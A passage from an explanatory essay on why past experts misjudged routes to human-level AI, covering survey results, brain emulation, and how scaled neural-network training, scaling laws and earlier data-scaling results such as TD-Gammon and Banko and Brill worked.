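One question was when people would understand the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 6 percent said people already did, about 44 percent said they would within fifty years, 29 percent chose "within the next 100 years or more", and 21 percent said never. Asked about the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised, 46 percent of 110 voters said within fifty years, 40 percent said later and 14 percent said never.

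But only 19 percent of 123 voters expected machines to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" within fifty years. This is odd, because one would expect the simulation to follow fairly soon once people understood the brain well enough to simulate human thought. One possible explanation, which Muehlhauser suggested, is that voters took "every aspect" to include consciousness. *AI@50 Survey*, by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, reports this suggestion and his suspicion that many of the voters were students. Goertzel, however, described them as handpicked academic researchers. Müller and Bostrom mention prominent researchers, a set of graduate students and a few theoreticians, so both descriptions may be partly right.

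The questions about the brain were also worded as if simulating thought would require understanding its mental steps or its overall architecture. Hanson's whole case for emulation was that it required neither kind of understanding. Voters who agreed with him could not say so, nor could those who expected machines to learn to think without much help from brain science.

The second poll took place in March 2009 at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described the answers of 21 participants, 17 of whom were actively doing AI research. The technical approaches they could choose included evolutionary learning, neural networks, a large store of hand-coded knowledge, probability theory, uncertain logic, and an integrative design that combined several approaches. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum,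 Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that a majority favoured an integrative design. Probability theory had the most support among the specific techniques, but no technique appealed strongly to more than a few people.

Ben Goertzel, who was well known in this small community, had been building an integrative design for years. The respondents were not anonymous, so politeness could have influenced their answers, though this doesn't show that it did. The sample was also only 21 people at a specialist conference, who don't represent AI researchers as a whole. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that people who attend such conferences are probably unusually optimistic about human-level AI.

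The results also depend on how the options were worded. Probability theory ranked first among individual techniques in 2009, but only 2.6 percent chose "Bayesian nets" in the later Müller and Bostrom survey. These are Pearl's networks, one of the best-known uses of probability in AI. Many people who thought probability was important probably would not have chosen that one tool. It seems unlikely that researchers had lost interest in probability within four years.

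In the 2009 survey, participants considered what would happen if governments or companies spent $100 billion a year on the problem (a typing error turned this into $1 billion for some of them), and their predicted dates changed by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. A few thought so much money would slow progress, because scholars would spend their time on fundraising and administration. These views make sense if the missing ingredient is an insight, but much less sense for scaled learning, where money buys the computing power that training requires.

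### Was emulation the view of one community?

In the Müller and Bostrom survey, emulation was the only approach on which the groups differed significantly. Among participants in the Oxford AGI conferences, 46 percent selected it, while none of the 29 most-cited authors did.

These percentages imply that about 49 respondents ticked emulation, about 33 of them from the AGI group. That group supplied two thirds of the ticks but only 42 percent of the replies. Without it, the share who ticked emulation falls from 29 percent to about 16. The other 16 or so ticks all came from the philosophy conference and the Greek association. Some of these may also be from AGI participants, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone in two groups once in each.

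Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 29 authors chose emulation. If each had a 29 percent chance of choosing it, a result of zero would occur in only about one in 20,000 surveys. Non-response is a bigger concern, because 71 of the 100 authors didn't reply at first. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of these by personal email and got two more answers, but they compared only the predicted dates. It is also unclear how much thought the 29 had given to emulation. They were cited for work on other methods, and some may never have seriously considered copying a brain. Their answers about neural networks did not differ significantly from everyone else's, so they were no better than the enthusiasts at identifying the approach that later succeeded.

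The AGI participants, on the other hand, were probably more familiar with the case for emulation than most groups of AI researchers. They met in the city where Sandberg and Bostrom had written the emulation roadmap. Müller and Bostrom organised one of the two conferences and hosted the other, and Sandberg helped to word the questionnaire.

Even in this circle, most people surveyed did not expect emulation to come first. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled participants at a conference that the Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011, and collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41 percent. One question asked how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Respondents had to circle the most likely of three answers, which measures expectations better than a checklist does. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose emulation,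 12 chose something substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose something completely artificial, related to the brain as planes are to birds. With so few answers, the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split among the three.

Philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and people from business did not differ significantly on this question. The groups were tiny, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result fits the idea that belonging to this circle mattered more than profession.

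Emulation was more prominent when respondents answered in their own words. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone that would make human-level AI likely within five years. Eight of the 24 answers they printed mentioned emulation or uploading, usually of an animal such as a dog or a monkey. None of the printed answers mentioned a network that improved steadily with more training data.

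So only a minority expected emulation to come first, even in the community that took it most seriously. That community stood out because a quarter to a half of its members thought emulation worth naming at all. The two results are not independent measurements of opinion, because Bostrom helped to run both surveys, and he and his colleagues hosted the meetings that supplied the enthusiasts.

Neuroscientists might have been better judges of emulation than AI researchers, but nobody surveyed a large number of them until 2024. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in how brains store memories. Only 12 percent of the specialists they invited and 7 percent of the others replied, despite offers of gift cards worth $75 and $20. The median respondent gave even odds of emulating a roundworm by about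 2045, a mouse by about 2065 and a human by about 2125.

Researchers disagreed about how much detail an emulation would need to capture. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. But most thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules, finer detail than most participants in the 2007 workshop had chosen. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that a preserved brain could in theory supply enough information for an emulation, or 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the activity of that brain's cells beforehand. Only about one in ten put the chance of ever emulating a human brain below 10 percent.

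## How did scaled learning work without a theory of intelligence?

In the years after the 2012 and 2013 survey, companies built the most capable AI systems by combining neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. They had to learn a great deal about training, but they didn't first have to settle what intelligence is.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes any such system by four ingredients: an architecture (how the units connect), a dataset, a task with a numerical measure of error, and a rule for changing the weights. People choose all four and can write each one down exactly, but they interact in such complicated ways during training that nobody can calculate from them what the finished network will be able to do.

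### Predicting the next piece of text

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how a current language model is made. A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models with their data, code and training logs. The largest has about 375 billion weights.

The team first chose an architecture, a version of the transformer, and filled it with random weights. In this state a network gives roughly equal probability to each of the 250,624 tokens it can produce, so its output is gibberish. At this stage, the builders must know which arrangements of units train reliably, but they don't have to supply any grammar, facts or rules of reasoning, or decide what any unit will do.

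The network is then trained on text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The right answer is the token that comes next in the passage, as it was for Mahoney's compression programs. The team used web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific papers. About 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, meaning that other models had written or rewritten them. The builders have to find out which mixtures of text lead to good models, mostly by experiment, but they don't need to know what a network learns from any particular page.

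Training also needs a single number for how badly the network is doing. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came at position i, its loss over n tokens is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

This is Mahoney's score, computed with natural logarithms and over tokens instead of characters. The untrained network's loss is about ln 250,624, or 12.4. The builders must be able to compute the loss and have some reason to think that lowering it is worth the money. They don't need a definition of intelligence, or even of a good sentence.

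Backpropagation then finds the slope of the loss for every weight, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The team did this about 450,000 times for its largest model, using about 34 million tokens each time and 15.1 trillion altogether. Steps that are too large make the loss jump about, and steps that are too small waste computing time, so the team tried many step sizes on small models. The best step size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of weights in use, and the team used that rule to set the step for the large models. It had also planned to use 67 million tokens per update, close to the figure for an earlier model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it halved the number because half as many usually gave a lower loss in small tests. None of these decisions required anyone to know what the network learned from a given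 update. Gyges explains in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that nobody can work out from reading the training code what the finished model will write when a user asks for a poem about bees.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

A model fresh from this stage continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. It learns to follow instructions through further training. Before that step, the K2-Horizon team trained its model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and increased the amount of text it could process at once from about 8,000 tokens to more than 500,000.

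The simplest method is imitation, in which builders collect examples of good responses and train the model to predict them token by token. They need good examples, but they don't have to explain what makes those examples good.

People can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of this. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) explains that people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses this method for open-ended quality, which cannot be checked automatically. It takes an existing preference network and marks down answers that run too long. The builders therefore need to know whose judgements to rely on and where the score might be unreliable, but they do not need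 a theory of what makes an explanation clear.

Other tasks have answers that a program can check. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) checked the model's answers to mathematical problems against known solutions. It also ran the model's code against tests and gave a reward only if the code passed every one. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and three are correct. One common method raises the probability of the tokens in those three attempts and lowers it for the other five. The builders must supply the problem and a reliable check, but they don't have to show the model how to solve the problem.

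Much skilled work has no such check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that for these tasks, DeepSeek wrote scoring guides, had the model grade answers against them, and trained it to grade better. This saves a lot of human labour, though someone still has to decide what belongs in the guides.

The K2-Horizon team trained five copies of its model, one each on search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged the weights of all five into one model, without having to know what the individual weights did. The merge took a few minutes, and the merged model kept most of what each copy had gained.

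### What the scaling formula predicts

Builders can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they want to know beforehand how well it will turn out. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 smaller models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on limited text. A and B scale these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

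For a model with 7 billion weights trained on 140 billion tokens of text, N^α is about 2,225, so the second term is 406.4/2,225, or 0.18. D^β is about 1,321, so the third term is 410.7/1,321, or 0.31. Adding E gives a loss of about 2.18. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, the two terms fall to 0.08 and 0.16, and the loss falls to about 1.94. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token (e^−L) rises from about 11 percent to about 14 percent. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computing.

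Those constants have since been superseded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The table applies both sets of constants to the same two models.

| Constants | Weights and tokens | E | Size term | Text term | Loss |
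|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 7 billion, 140 billion | 1.690 | 0.183 | 0.311 | 2.18 |
| Published in 2022 | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 7 billion, 140 billion | 1.817 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.17 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The two sets of constants predict similar losses but imply quite different ratios of training tokens to weights. The 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per weight for a large model. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for their own large model, Chinchilla, because two other methods had pointed to that figure. The corrected constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) includes a derivation showing that when α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio hardly changes as compute budgets grow.

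The formula is a curve fitted to results, and such curves are usually less reliable outside the range of their data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that this formula describes the original data well, but that its predictions get worse the further it is extended to larger training budgets.

It also predicts only the loss, so a builder can't use it to work out which abilities a new model will have, such as translation, programming or legal knowledge. DeepMind's Chinchilla took about as much computing to train as its earlier model Gopher, but it had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion and learned from much more text. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0, but Chinchilla did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Chance may explain some of this, because several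 of the subject tests have only about a hundred questions. It is a less likely explanation for the results on offensive language. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from each model and found almost no difference in how toxic they were, although Chinchilla was clearly better at predicting text.

People who forecast the exam scores directly did not do well either. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that score in March 2022.

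### From photographs to agents

The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest had 60 million weights. In a new prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper on the network, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that most vision researchers had thought people had to design a vision system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. A leading conference had rejected a paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design such a system.

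The winning network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, in five or six days, on two graphics cards of the kind people bought for video games. Allowed five guesses per picture, it missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Its makers wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". (GPUs are graphics processors.)

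Language took a few years longer. The usual networks for text processed a sentence in order, so each step had to wait for the one before. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces these sequential steps with attention, in which the network computes how much each token should draw on each of the others. During training, a computer can do this for all the tokens in a passage at once. The first transformers translated better than earlier systems and took much less time to train.

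In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. They advised anyone with ten times as much computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Several organisations followed this general approach and trained large models on about 300 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at between one and two tokens per weight, far below the later figure of 20. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in Kaplan's advice partly to the use of one training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be. They concluded that weights and text should grow in equal proportion.

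Developers have since trained models on well over 20 tokens per weight. A ratio of 20 minimises the compute needed for training, but a smaller model trained on more text needs less compute to run. The K2-Horizon team trained its 7-billion-weight model on about 3,000 tokens per weight.

After that, much of the progress came from the later stages of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek made R1, the reasoning model it released in 2025. DeepSeek first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, then trained the model to imitate its own best answers, and finally used reinforcement learning again.

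DeepSeek-V4, from 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights, nearly 27,000 times as many as the 2012 network. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens and can take in a million at once. DeepSeek judged the model's reasoning to be three to six months behind that of the best closed models. The largest K2-Horizon model, from November 2026, can search the web, repair software and work through long jobs with office tools. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of such jobs, ahead of four other recent open models and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Terra. It was weakest against its rivals in expert-level science. The strongest closed models can do more than these open ones.

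### How much did people have to discover?

Faster graphics cards would not have been enough without insights into how to design and train the network. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used a design that applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each place. They replaced the smooth curve inside each unit with a simpler rule, max(0, x), and a test network then reached the same error in about a sixth of the time. They also shifted and mirrored the photographs to make more of them, because 1.2 million were too few for 60 million weights. These insights concerned training and the general nature of pictures, and a person could have all of them without knowing how people recognise objects.

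In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing such insights saved in training language models. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the amount of computing had grown about ten million times. Then they removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

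Two changes mattered far more: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the rebalancing of weights and text in 2022. Together they account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's advantage also grew with the amount of computing used, so someone who compared the two designs on a small computer would have badly underrated it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

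These numbers are rough. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated very far, and they leave out everything that happens after the first stage of training. But they give a partial answer to the question Hanson had told people counting on future insights to ask, which was how many they would need. For predicting text, two large insights and many small ones seem to have been most of what was needed.

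Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer as a better and faster way to process sequences, and tested it on translation and sentence parsing. Its design specifies how information passes between tokens, but not what a network should do with that information in order to reason. A defender of Yudkowsky might still say that the transformer was the missing insight, but that seems too generous.

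Builders use mathematics, then check whether it helps. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek gives a theoretical reason for updating one group of weights differently, and reports that the new method also did better in practice. For DeepSeek-V4, the company restricted certain connections in a way that provably stops signals from growing as they pass through them. When the loss still kept spiking, it found two remedies by experiment: capping extreme values inside the network, and using slightly out-of-date weights to decide which parts of the network handle each token. DeepSeek wrote that a full theoretical understanding of why these remedies work "remains an open question".

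Simon and colleagues likewise say that the whole field's methods come mostly from trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They expect this to change, and point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics. They already see simple laws and solvable special cases that a theory of training might build on. The person in Yudkowsky's parable who wanted to train a network to do arithmetic would have needed to know far more about training than the parable suggests.

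### LeCun's case for new ideas

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he thinks the same approach can't produce the kind of intelligence seen in animals and people, which for him includes understanding the physical world and planning. He says that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" first.

LeCun's first reason is that a language model can give a probability to every possible next token, because there is a finite list of them, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. He would instead train a network to summarise what it sees, leave out the details that nobody could predict, and make its predictions about the summary. He compares this to using the gas law to calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. He also argues that a pure language model can't plan, because it doesn't predict the results of possible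 actions and search for the best one. Systems that generate many answers and choose among them do search, he says, but in a primitive way. Finally, he thinks experts can never write enough example answers, so a model that looks brilliant may fail on a question slightly outside its training.

LeCun's strongest point is about video. He had worked on predicting it for at least ten years and found it much harder than predicting text, which fits the slow progress of household robots. His point about examples is somewhat weaker now, because a model that trains on checkable tasks doesn't need an expert's answer to every question. LeCun himself mentions that a computer can run programs and check proofs. The lack of a separate planner has held models back less than his argument would suggest, at least outside the physical world, since models like K2-Horizon now complete long jobs on a computer. He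 also admits he was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for text, which is a reason to be careful with arguments from principle, including his, about what prediction can't do.

If LeCun is right, the missing ideas are still about how to train networks. The summaries in his design are learned, not specified by hand. The main difficulty he describes is a problem with the training method, since a network can make prediction trivially easy by producing the same summary for everything. LeCun and those who want to scale up existing methods disagree about how much more researchers need to understand about the training process, but neither side is waiting for a theory of intelligence.

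## Why was scaled learning given so little weight?

In the twenty years before 2012, researchers working on backgammon, speech, translation and grammar checking published results suggesting that learning improves with scale. Apart from Moravec and Legg, the people who argued about routes to human-level AI gave these results little weight, for several reasons, some of them good.

### Backgammon from random play

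Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. It started with random weights, so its first games were senseless and could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. At each turn the network scored the position after every legal move, and the program played the move with the best score. It then adjusted the weights by

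Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where Yₜ is the result the network predicted at move t, α sets the size of the step, ∇Yₖ holds the slopes of its prediction at move k (one for each weight), and the sum runs over all moves up to t. Suppose a player's predicted chance of winning has just risen from 50 to 60 percent. The program then shifts the weights so that the network would have given higher predictions for the positions leading up to this one. The number λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction fade with distance. With λ at 0.7, the prediction from three moves earlier gets about a third of the full correction. At the end of the game, the program uses the real result in place of the next prediction.

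At first Tesauro gave the network only the number of checkers on each point. With 40 hidden units and 200,000 practice games, it reached a strong intermediate level, matching his earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' games using features he designed by hand. Larger networks with more practice played better, which he called "good scaling behavior".

He then added Neurogammon's features to the program, and later gave it more training and a short look-ahead search, and it reached master level. Against leading human players it lost 13 points over 51 games in 1991 and 7 points over 38 games in 1992. A later version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Tournament players changed a standard opening move after seeing the program's analysis.

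An observer still had grounds for doubt. Master-level play had needed hand-designed features, and nobody had matched the success in another game. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair suggested that the program succeeded mostly because of the nature of backgammon. They took a network with 3,980 weights, added random noise to a copy to make a challenger, and played the two against each other. If the challenger won enough games, they moved the original weights 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's. This crude method used neither backpropagation nor temporal differences, yet they judged its best players to be about as good as Tesauro's early ones. The dice in backgammon push players into many different positions and keep the result uncertain until late, so a program that plays itself is less likely to keep repeating a narrow style of play. Tesauro had also expected chess and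 Go to be harder, and no network mastered Go from random self-play until 2017.

### Speech and translation

In 1971 a study group under the AI pioneer Allen Newell recommended that speech recognition programs use many more sources of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, which the speech researchers Raj Reddy and James Baker helped to write, describes two systems that Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built. In Hearsay, separate modules for different kinds of knowledge cooperated, while Dragon relied on one fairly simple statistical model.

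Dragon's designers treated a speaker as moving through a series of hidden states, such as the successive parts of a word. Each state produces sounds with certain probabilities, and the next state depends only on the current one. Training adjusts the probabilities to make a collection of recorded speech as likely as possible. The recogniser then searches for the words that best account for a new recording.

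Linguists knew that real grammar is too complicated for such a model, and AI experts doubted that it could represent the higher kinds of knowledge in Newell's report. It worked well enough anyway and became the standard approach. In 1987 the group's Sphinx system could recognise speech from many different speakers, mainly because it had learned from recordings of many people. Other language researchers were slow to accept statistical methods. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, a colleague recalls only gradually coming to appreciate the methods that Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, had developed with his group.

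The same thing happened in translation about two decades later. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, recall a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google that one of them attended. Och showed a chart on which translation quality rose by about the same amount each time Google doubled the training text, up to more than a trillion words. The audience was visibly shaken, because years of cleverer research suddenly looked unimportant. Google's program checked whether a sentence was good English by looking up how often each of its short word sequences had occurred in the training text. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained such models on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored as many as 300 billion sequences.

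These systems learned from data and improved with more of it, but they weren't neural networks. Until about 2010 the best speech recognisers modelled sounds with mixtures of bell curves. Researchers built a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, but the idea attracted little interest for almost a decade.

### A thousand times more text

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted to build a better grammar checker. Before inventing a new method, they tested what happened if they gave existing methods far more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001), they used the task of choosing between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". The experimenter hides the word, and the program uses the surrounding words to choose the right one. As with Mahoney's compression programs, the text supplies the correct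 answer. Earlier studies had used less than a million words for training, while Banko and Brill used a billion.

Banko and Brill tried four learning methods, and the accuracy of each rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text. All four were still improving at a billion words. In their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, the worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with one million. A simple method that looked only at the neighbouring words was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion.

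In the companion paper, Banko and Brill also plotted accuracy against the amount of text, up to a million words, and the curve seems to level off. They used a linear scale, on which any logarithmic curve flattens. If every tenfold increase in text adds five percentage points, accuracy rises five points between 100,000 and a million words, but the last 300,000 words add less than one point. Most of the field worked with about a million words, so it is easy to see why researchers thought more text would hardly help.

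Banko and Brill were careful about how far their result applied, because few tasks come with ready-made answers. So they also tested whether a program could label its own examples. They trained ten versions of a classifier on a million words, kept the new examples that all ten labeled the same way, and retrained on those.

| Training text | Accuracy on "then" or "than" | Accuracy on "among" or "between" |
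|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct answers | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus 10 million words of the program's own labels | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| The same, plus 100 million | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus 500 million | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

The gains from self-labelled text were small and then disappeared. Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the mistakes one method still made after training on a billion words. They thought more text might fix 57 percent of them, but another 42 percent depended on context the method couldn't use, however much text it had. A 2002 reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words did not give stable estimates of how common some words are.

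Eight years later three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, generalised the lesson in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They wrote that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. One of their examples was a program that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the gap with material from other photographs. It did poorly with thousands of photographs and quite well with millions. By contrast, a project that encoded a chemistry textbook by hand had cost $10,000 per page.

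Yet in 2009 these advocates of data, who were among the best informed, recommended a different kind of model from the neural networks that later succeeded. They suggested memorising specific phrases and relying on the words people already use. They warned that abstract representations without counterparts in language "are hard to learn or validate and tend to lose information". Large language models work by learning such representations.

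### Hinton's networks and their rivals

In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights to read handwritten digits. They trained it one layer at a time. The first layer learned patterns in the images without using labels, the next learned patterns in the first layer's outputs, and so on. Then they adjusted all the layers together. Legg had this network, called a deep belief network, on his list in 2009.

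On 10,000 test images the network made 125 mistakes. A support vector machine, the most fashionable rival method, made about 140. This method separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them, and its training problem has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find. A difference of about 15 mistakes in 10,000 gave researchers little reason to switch to a method that was harder to train and analyse. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Harris called the word "Neural" in the name of the field's main conference "just a fossil".

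Neural networks had also repeatedly fallen short of expectations. In 1958 the US Navy told reporters that it expected an early network, the perceptron, to lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not compute some basic functions. Interest revived with backpropagation in the 1980s and faded again in the 1990s.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known for an essay on scaling neural networks, has described how the field looked to an interested outsider in 2008. He thought it was obvious that neural networks could think, because people think with them, but he found the results astonishingly unimpressive. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom he remembers as promoting his own laboratory's work at every opportunity, had nothing better to show than wins in contests to recognize simple handwritten digits. Gwern says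 that he and nearly everyone he knew who looked into networks thought they were an extremely long way off, and that only Legg got their prospects and timing roughly right. He wrote this in 2023, when he knew the outcome, and he was describing one online community. Someone who replied to him remembered a talk Hinton gave at Google in 2007 as the first real leap in decades, but the digit scores fit Gwern's account better.

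### Too little computing power?

Neural networks did lack the computing power they needed. Training the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest took roughly 5×10¹⁷ operations. A desktop computer from 2000 that performed 10⁹ operations per second would have needed about sixteen years.

Text was less of a problem than computing power. Saphra and colleagues point out that the 2 trillion tokens Google used in 2007 are comparable to the training data of language models in 2023. But training a network with a billion weights on that much text takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹² = 1.2×10²² operations, which would have occupied the fastest supercomputer of 2007 for more than nine months. Google counted word sequences instead because that took far less computation.

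Researchers also assumed that experiments would have modest budgets. Banko and Brill estimated that having people check the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would cost about $15 million, which they called clearly not feasible. Companies have since spent several times as much on a single training run.

The shortage explains why nobody had seen a large network perform well, but it is a poor excuse for AI forecasters. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all expected computers to become thousands of times faster, yet they used their hardware charts mostly to estimate when a machine would match the brain. The same charts implied that researchers would soon be able to train their existing learning methods at a far larger scale, and Banko and Brill had shown that results at one scale could be a poor predictor of results at another.

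### Doubts about backpropagation

Experts also had technical reasons to think bigger networks would fail. The programmer Jacob Cannell recalls in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) that networks in the 1990s worked on small problems but scaled badly, and that no theory suggested they would ever do better. Bostrom's 1998 complaint that training was too slow was common.

One worry was that training could get stuck in local minima. Because backpropagation only moves towards lower error, it might stop where any small change to the weights would raise the error, even if other weights would give a much lower one.

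Another worry was that the error signal would vanish before it reached the early layers. Backpropagation carries this signal back one layer at a time, multiplying it by the slope of the curve inside each unit. For the S-shaped curve that many networks used, this slope is at most one quarter. If the weights are around 1, ten layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the early layers learn almost nothing.

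Neither worry turned out to be a fundamental obstacle, though both were reasonable. Tesauro had already noted in 1995 that weights at a local minimum were often good enough in practice, and Cannell reports that researchers later stopped regarding local minima as the main problem. The rule max(0, x), which Krizhevsky and his colleagues used, has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so the signal doesn't shrink there. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group used a graphics card, plain backpropagation and many distorted copies of the digit images to train networks with up to 12 million weights. They made 35 mistakes on Hinton's 10,000 test images.

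This explanation best fits the experts of the 1990s. It fits less well after 2010, because by then an old method had beaten the newer ones, mostly because it ran on faster hardware.

### A mind full of modules

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the evolutionary psychologists Yudkowsky drew on, described the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", with separate ones for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. In a passage Yudkowsky quoted in 2002, they wrote that evolution has no special tendency to build simple, general principles into its designs. If human intelligence depends on hundreds of inherited programs, a learning procedure that starts from random weights lacks nearly everything needed to produce it.

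Yudkowsky supported this view with an argument about genes. If an eye needs five independent genes, and each occurs in only 20 percent of a population, then one individual in 3,125 has a complete eye. Genes for complicated organs must therefore be nearly universal in a species. He thought AI researchers had to reproduce this enormous shared machinery before worrying about what makes one person cleverer than another.

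Halevy and colleagues at Google also wrote of "physics envy", and like Yudkowsky they thought human behaviour too messy for an elegant theory. But they concluded that the complexity should come from data, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that people would have to design a complicated mind.

Cannell held almost the opposite view of the brain. He proposed that people inherit a learning and reward system, a rough brain layout and a few simple circuits, and learn everything else. He argued that the genome has no room to specify in detail an area like the first visual area, which has about 200 million neurons in humans, so it builds such areas by repeating a simple pattern. The rewired ferrets that Bostrom had cited support this view, as do blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. These people process the clicks largely in brain areas that sighted people use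 for vision, and evolution can hardly have given people a module for that.

Cannell admitted that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, which seems to favour inherited modules. He also wrote after deep learning had succeeded and counted its success as evidence, so his essay doesn't show that anyone ignored a good forecast. But the first ferret experiments were public by the 1990s, and Yudkowsky's own paper mentioned evidence that the brain's face-recognition machinery also helps people become experts at telling other kinds of object apart.

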